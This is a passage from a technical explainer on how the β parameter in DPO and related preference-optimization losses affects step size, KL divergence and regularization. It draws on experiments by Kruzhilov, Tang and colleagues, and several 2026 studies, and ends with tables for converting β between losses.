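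At small β, the six losses had similar KL divergences. This is consistent with the local theory, because the quadratic penalty has little effect in these runs, even though they are where κ describes the losses best. At β = 0.01 and a margin of 20, for example, the penalty offsets 10% of the linear term under DPO and 20% under the squared loss.

In a separate evaluation, Tang and colleagues found no such gap between the losses. They trained on the original human labels and had a prompted PaLM 2 model compare the resulting summaries with the starting model's on 2,000 examples. Every loss did best with β between 0.1 and 1, the peaks were similar, and win rates dropped faster at large β. The labels, judge and opponent all differed from those in the first sweep, so it is unclear which difference moved the optimum. In direct comparisons at β = 0.1, the losses were mostly on a par, and the choice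 of loss mattered less than the choice of β.

### KL that rises and then falls

Kruzhilov isolated the effect of β on step size by using plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which does not rescale gradients. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 with LoRA on 36,299 preference pairs from HelpSteer3 for six epochs, with batches of 24 and a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for every β. At zero margin the slope of the DPO loss is −β/2, so the first gradient should be proportional to β, and it was to within about 2% over a 20-fold range of β.

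The table shows part of the sweep. Kruzhilov estimated KL(π_θ, π_ref) per token from eight sampled responses to each of 256 held-out prompts, at the epoch where the model best separated held-out pairs. The figures are averages over two to five seeds, except the one at β = 0.3, which comes from a single run.

| β | KL per token | Average margin | β × average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.042 | 16 | 0.008 |
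| 0.001 | 0.353 | 28 | 0.03 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 | 0.38 |
| 0.01 | 0.540 | 75 | 0.75 |
| 0.04 | 0.130 | 29 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.010 | 12 | 3.7 |

If β only limited drift, the KL divergence would be highest in the first row. Instead it rises 24-fold before falling 100-fold.

The last column shows that closeness to the reference is a poor guide to the expansion's accuracy. At β = 0.0025 the policy had moved furthest from the reference, but the average scaled margin was 0.38, well within the range where the parabola fits the DPO loss. About 5% of pairs had scaled margins above 1.8. At β = 0.3 the policy had barely moved, but the average scaled margin was far beyond the parabola's minimum at u = 2.

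### The stopping threshold

To explain the peak, Kruzhilov assumes that a pair effectively stops moving once the slope of its loss falls below some threshold. The paper calls this threshold τ; here it is δ, to keep it apart from IPO's τ. It stands for several things at once: noise in the gradients, the decaying learning rate and the limited length of the run. Under DPO, the pair stops when

βσ(−βρ) = δ.

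Since σ(−βρ) = 1/(1 + exp(βρ)), this means 1 + exp(βρ) = β/δ, and therefore

ρ = (1/β) log(β/δ − 1).

The slope is steepest at the start, where it is β/2. If β is at most 2δ, even that is below the threshold, and the pair never moves. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. Above it, the final margin first rises with β and then falls. To find the peak, write v = β/δ − 1, so that ρ = log v / (δ(1 + v)). Setting the derivative to zero gives

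log v = 1 + 1/v,

whose solution is v ≈ 3.59. The largest margin, about 0.278/δ, thus occurs at β ≈ 4.59δ.

The Taylor expansion nearly reproduces this result. Replacing the exact slope with (β/2)(1 − βρ/2) gives

ρ = (2/β)(1 − 2δ/β),

with the same dead zone and a peak of 0.25/δ at β = 4δ. The linear term explains the rise, because its gradient grows with β, and the quadratic term explains the fall. No higher-order terms are needed.

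The measured peak lay between β = 0.0025 and 0.003, which implies δ ≈ 0.0006 and a dead zone up to about 0.0012. A second estimate, from the shape of the whole margin curve, was 6% higher. Both estimates come from the same sweep, so their agreement is a consistency check rather than a successful prediction. The formula also needs a free vertical scale because the average margins were only about 35% as high as it implies.

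The dead zone is probably a matter of slowness. A run of fixed length produces a peak even without a threshold. Holding t fixed in exp(u) + u = 1 + β²t and maximizing ρ = u/β leads to

(2 − u)(exp(u) − 1) = 0,

so the margin peaks at the β for which u = 2. For small β the margin is simply βt/2. Kruzhilov's learning rates and initial gradients imply t ≈ 57,000, which gives margins of 14 at β = 0.0005 and 28 at β = 0.001. Both values of β are inside the supposed dead zone, and the measured margins were 16 and 28. This simpler model has its own weakness. It puts the peak at β ≈ 0.012, over four times too high, partly because it ignores that the margin became more sensitive to the weights during training.

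A larger β is usually read as a stronger tie to the reference policy, and the optimum of the DPO loss does move closer to the reference as β grows. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026), another study of β in DPO, instead treats a larger β as higher "alignment pressure" and a weaker tie. Kruzhilov's results show that this description can look right to the left of the peak, where a larger β moves the policy further because the steps are larger. It fails once training gets far enough toward the optimum.

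### Separating step size from regularization

Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide the DPO loss by β and subtract a constant, which gives

(1/β) log((1 + exp(−βρ))/2) = −ρ/2 + βρ²/8 − β³ρ⁴/192 + …

For any β > 0, this normalized loss has the same minimizers as DPO. Its slope at zero margin is always −1/2, and to second order β now multiplies only the penalty. As β approaches zero, only the preference term, −ρ/2, remains, and nothing limits the margin. In the experiments, runs at β = 0 were less stable than the others.

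For the other losses in the family, dividing f(βρ) by β|f'(0)| likewise gives a constant plus −ρ + ½κβρ² and higher-order terms. All the losses then have the same linear term, −ρ, and κβ is the weight of the quadratic penalty.

With plain SGD, normalizing the loss is equivalent to changing the learning rate. A normalized run with learning rate βη should therefore match a DPO run with learning rate η, and the results closely matched in Kruzhilov's experiments. Two DPO settings had length-adjusted win rates of 48.6% and 62.4% on AlpacaEval 2, and their normalized counterparts had 49.4% and 63.4%. The normalized loss is a clearer way to set β and the learning rate, but there is no evidence so far that it trains better models than well-tuned DPO.

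Those two DPO settings also show that models with nearly equal validation losses can differ greatly in KL divergence. One used β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 10⁻³, the other β = 0.02 and half that learning rate. After six epochs on UltraFeedback, their validation losses were 0.521 and 0.522, but their KL divergences per token were 0.81 and 0.28. The DPO loss depends only on βρ, so a margin of 100 at β = 0.01 gives the same loss as a margin of 50 at β = 0.02. Choosing β by the lowest validation loss would have been an almost random choice between two quite different models. The losses of such pairs do not always match, and on a noisier dataset of human preferences they differed by up to 0.03.

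### How far adaptive optimizers hide the effect

Most developers train with Adam or a variant, which rescales gradients and so cancels a constant factor such as β. The cancellation is not complete because Adam adds a small number, 10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch, to the divisor, but this matters only when the gradients are tiny.

Kruzhilov estimates the β at which this number would halve the size of the updates at the start of training. It is about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for the Qwen model on UltraFeedback and 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for a 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model on another dataset, and it falls as gradients grow. The usual range for DPO, from 0.01 to 0.2, is far above these values, so β has almost no direct effect on the step size under Adam, and we would expect to see only the falling side of the KL curve. The dead zone reappears when β is extremely small. With AdamW on UltraFeedback, the Qwen model hardly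 moved at β = 10⁻⁶ but learned clearly at 10⁻³.

Tang and colleagues used Adafactor, which also rescales gradients, so the effect of β on step size probably doesn't explain the differences between losses in their sweep.

### Two sweeps from 2026

Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, varied β under more typical conditions. They fine-tuned all weights of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT for one epoch on about 209,000 pairs, using 8-bit AdamW, a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and batches of 128. Across seven values of β from 0.2 to 0.002, the average score of standard DPO on 11 benchmarks peaked around β = 0.02 and fell sharply at smaller values. At 0.002 the model had lost almost all of its performance. One would expect this if a small β lets the policy drift too far, although benchmark scores do not measure the drift.

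A control experiment in the same paper suggests that the collapse was not due to β alone. Dutulescu and colleagues multiplied the log-ratio of every token in the rejected responses by 0.489 and left the preferred responses unchanged. At β = 0.002 this model averaged 45.7, compared with 39.9 before preference training. (Their full method, which gives each rejected token its own weight, reached 47.8.) The weighting may have helped because a drop shared by both responses no longer cancels out of the margin. If both log-ratios fall by 10, the ordinary margin stays the same, but the weighted margin falls by 5.1 and the loss rises. So the best β depends on what else in the loss restrains the policy.

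Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, found an even stronger preference for small values. They trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback and measured length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| β | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO win rate | 19.2% | 10.4% | 8.7% | 8.3% | 6.6% |

The model had scored 6.8% before preference training, so DPO at β = 0.8 produced no measurable improvement. The smallest β tested worked best, and the optimum may be lower still. Qu and colleagues also tracked σ(−βρ), the factor that scales the DPO gradient, and found that it shrank faster early in training when β was larger.

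Across these studies, the best β ranges from 0.01 to about 10. Response length may explain part of this range. Margins add up over tokens, so long chat responses reach a given scaled margin at a smaller β than short summaries do. The models, data and judges differ too, and nobody has separated these causes.

### Moving a value from one loss to another

As shown earlier, DPO at β = 0.1 corresponds to IPO at τ = 0.025 because both have the same κβ, but this correspondence holds only while scaled margins stay well below 1.

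For longer runs, it makes more sense to match the margins that minimize the losses, which depend on how often the labels agree. The table gives the factor by which to multiply the squared loss's β to get the β at which another loss has the same minimizing margin for a pair.

| Loss | 60% agreement | 75% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, Savage | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 4.7 | no match |
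| Exponential | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.3 | no match |
| Hinge | 5 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.02 | 1 |
| Truncated quadratic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

κ gives the right factor for the logistic and exponential losses when raters are nearly evenly split. As agreement grows, the factor rises without limit, so a tenfold difference like the one in the GPO sweep is possible without any fault in the local theory. For the hinge loss the factor falls instead. (At 100% agreement, the hinge and truncated quadratic losses accept any larger margin as well; the table uses the smallest.) No single conversion can be right for a dataset that mixes clear and doubtful preferences.

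Copying the number unchanged is still common. Dutulescu and colleagues compared DPO at β = 0.1 with IPO at τ = 0.1, explaining that the IPO paper gives no recipe for language models. Near the reference, this makes IPO's penalty four times as strong relative to its preference term. For a pair with 90% agreement, the optimal margin is 22 under DPO and 4 under IPO. IPO averaged 40.7 on their benchmarks and DPO 41.0, but this comparison cannot show which loss is better, because the strength of regularization changed along with the loss. The same paper used β = 10 for SimPO, a hundred times DPO's value, but SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens, so for two responses of 100 tokens each, this is equivalent to using 0.1 with summed log-probabilities.

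The learning rate may need converting too. At zero margin, the slope of the DPO loss with β = 0.1 is −0.05. The slope of the original IPO loss, (ρ − 1/(2τ))², is −1/τ, or −40 at the matching τ = 0.025. Under plain SGD with the same learning rate, the first IPO step would therefore be 800 times as large as the first DPO step. Lowering τ makes the IPO step even larger, whereas lowering β makes the DPO step smaller. Adam removes most of this difference, but many training programs first clip gradients to a fixed maximum size, which would affect the two losses very differently.

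At the same β, the squared loss regularizes more strongly than the logistic loss, both near the reference and at large margins. The same β can therefore produce different KL divergences under different losses, and the best β for one loss may be far from the best for another. A fair comparison requires tuning β separately for each loss, over at least a factor of ten, and measuring KL on fresh samples from the trained policies.
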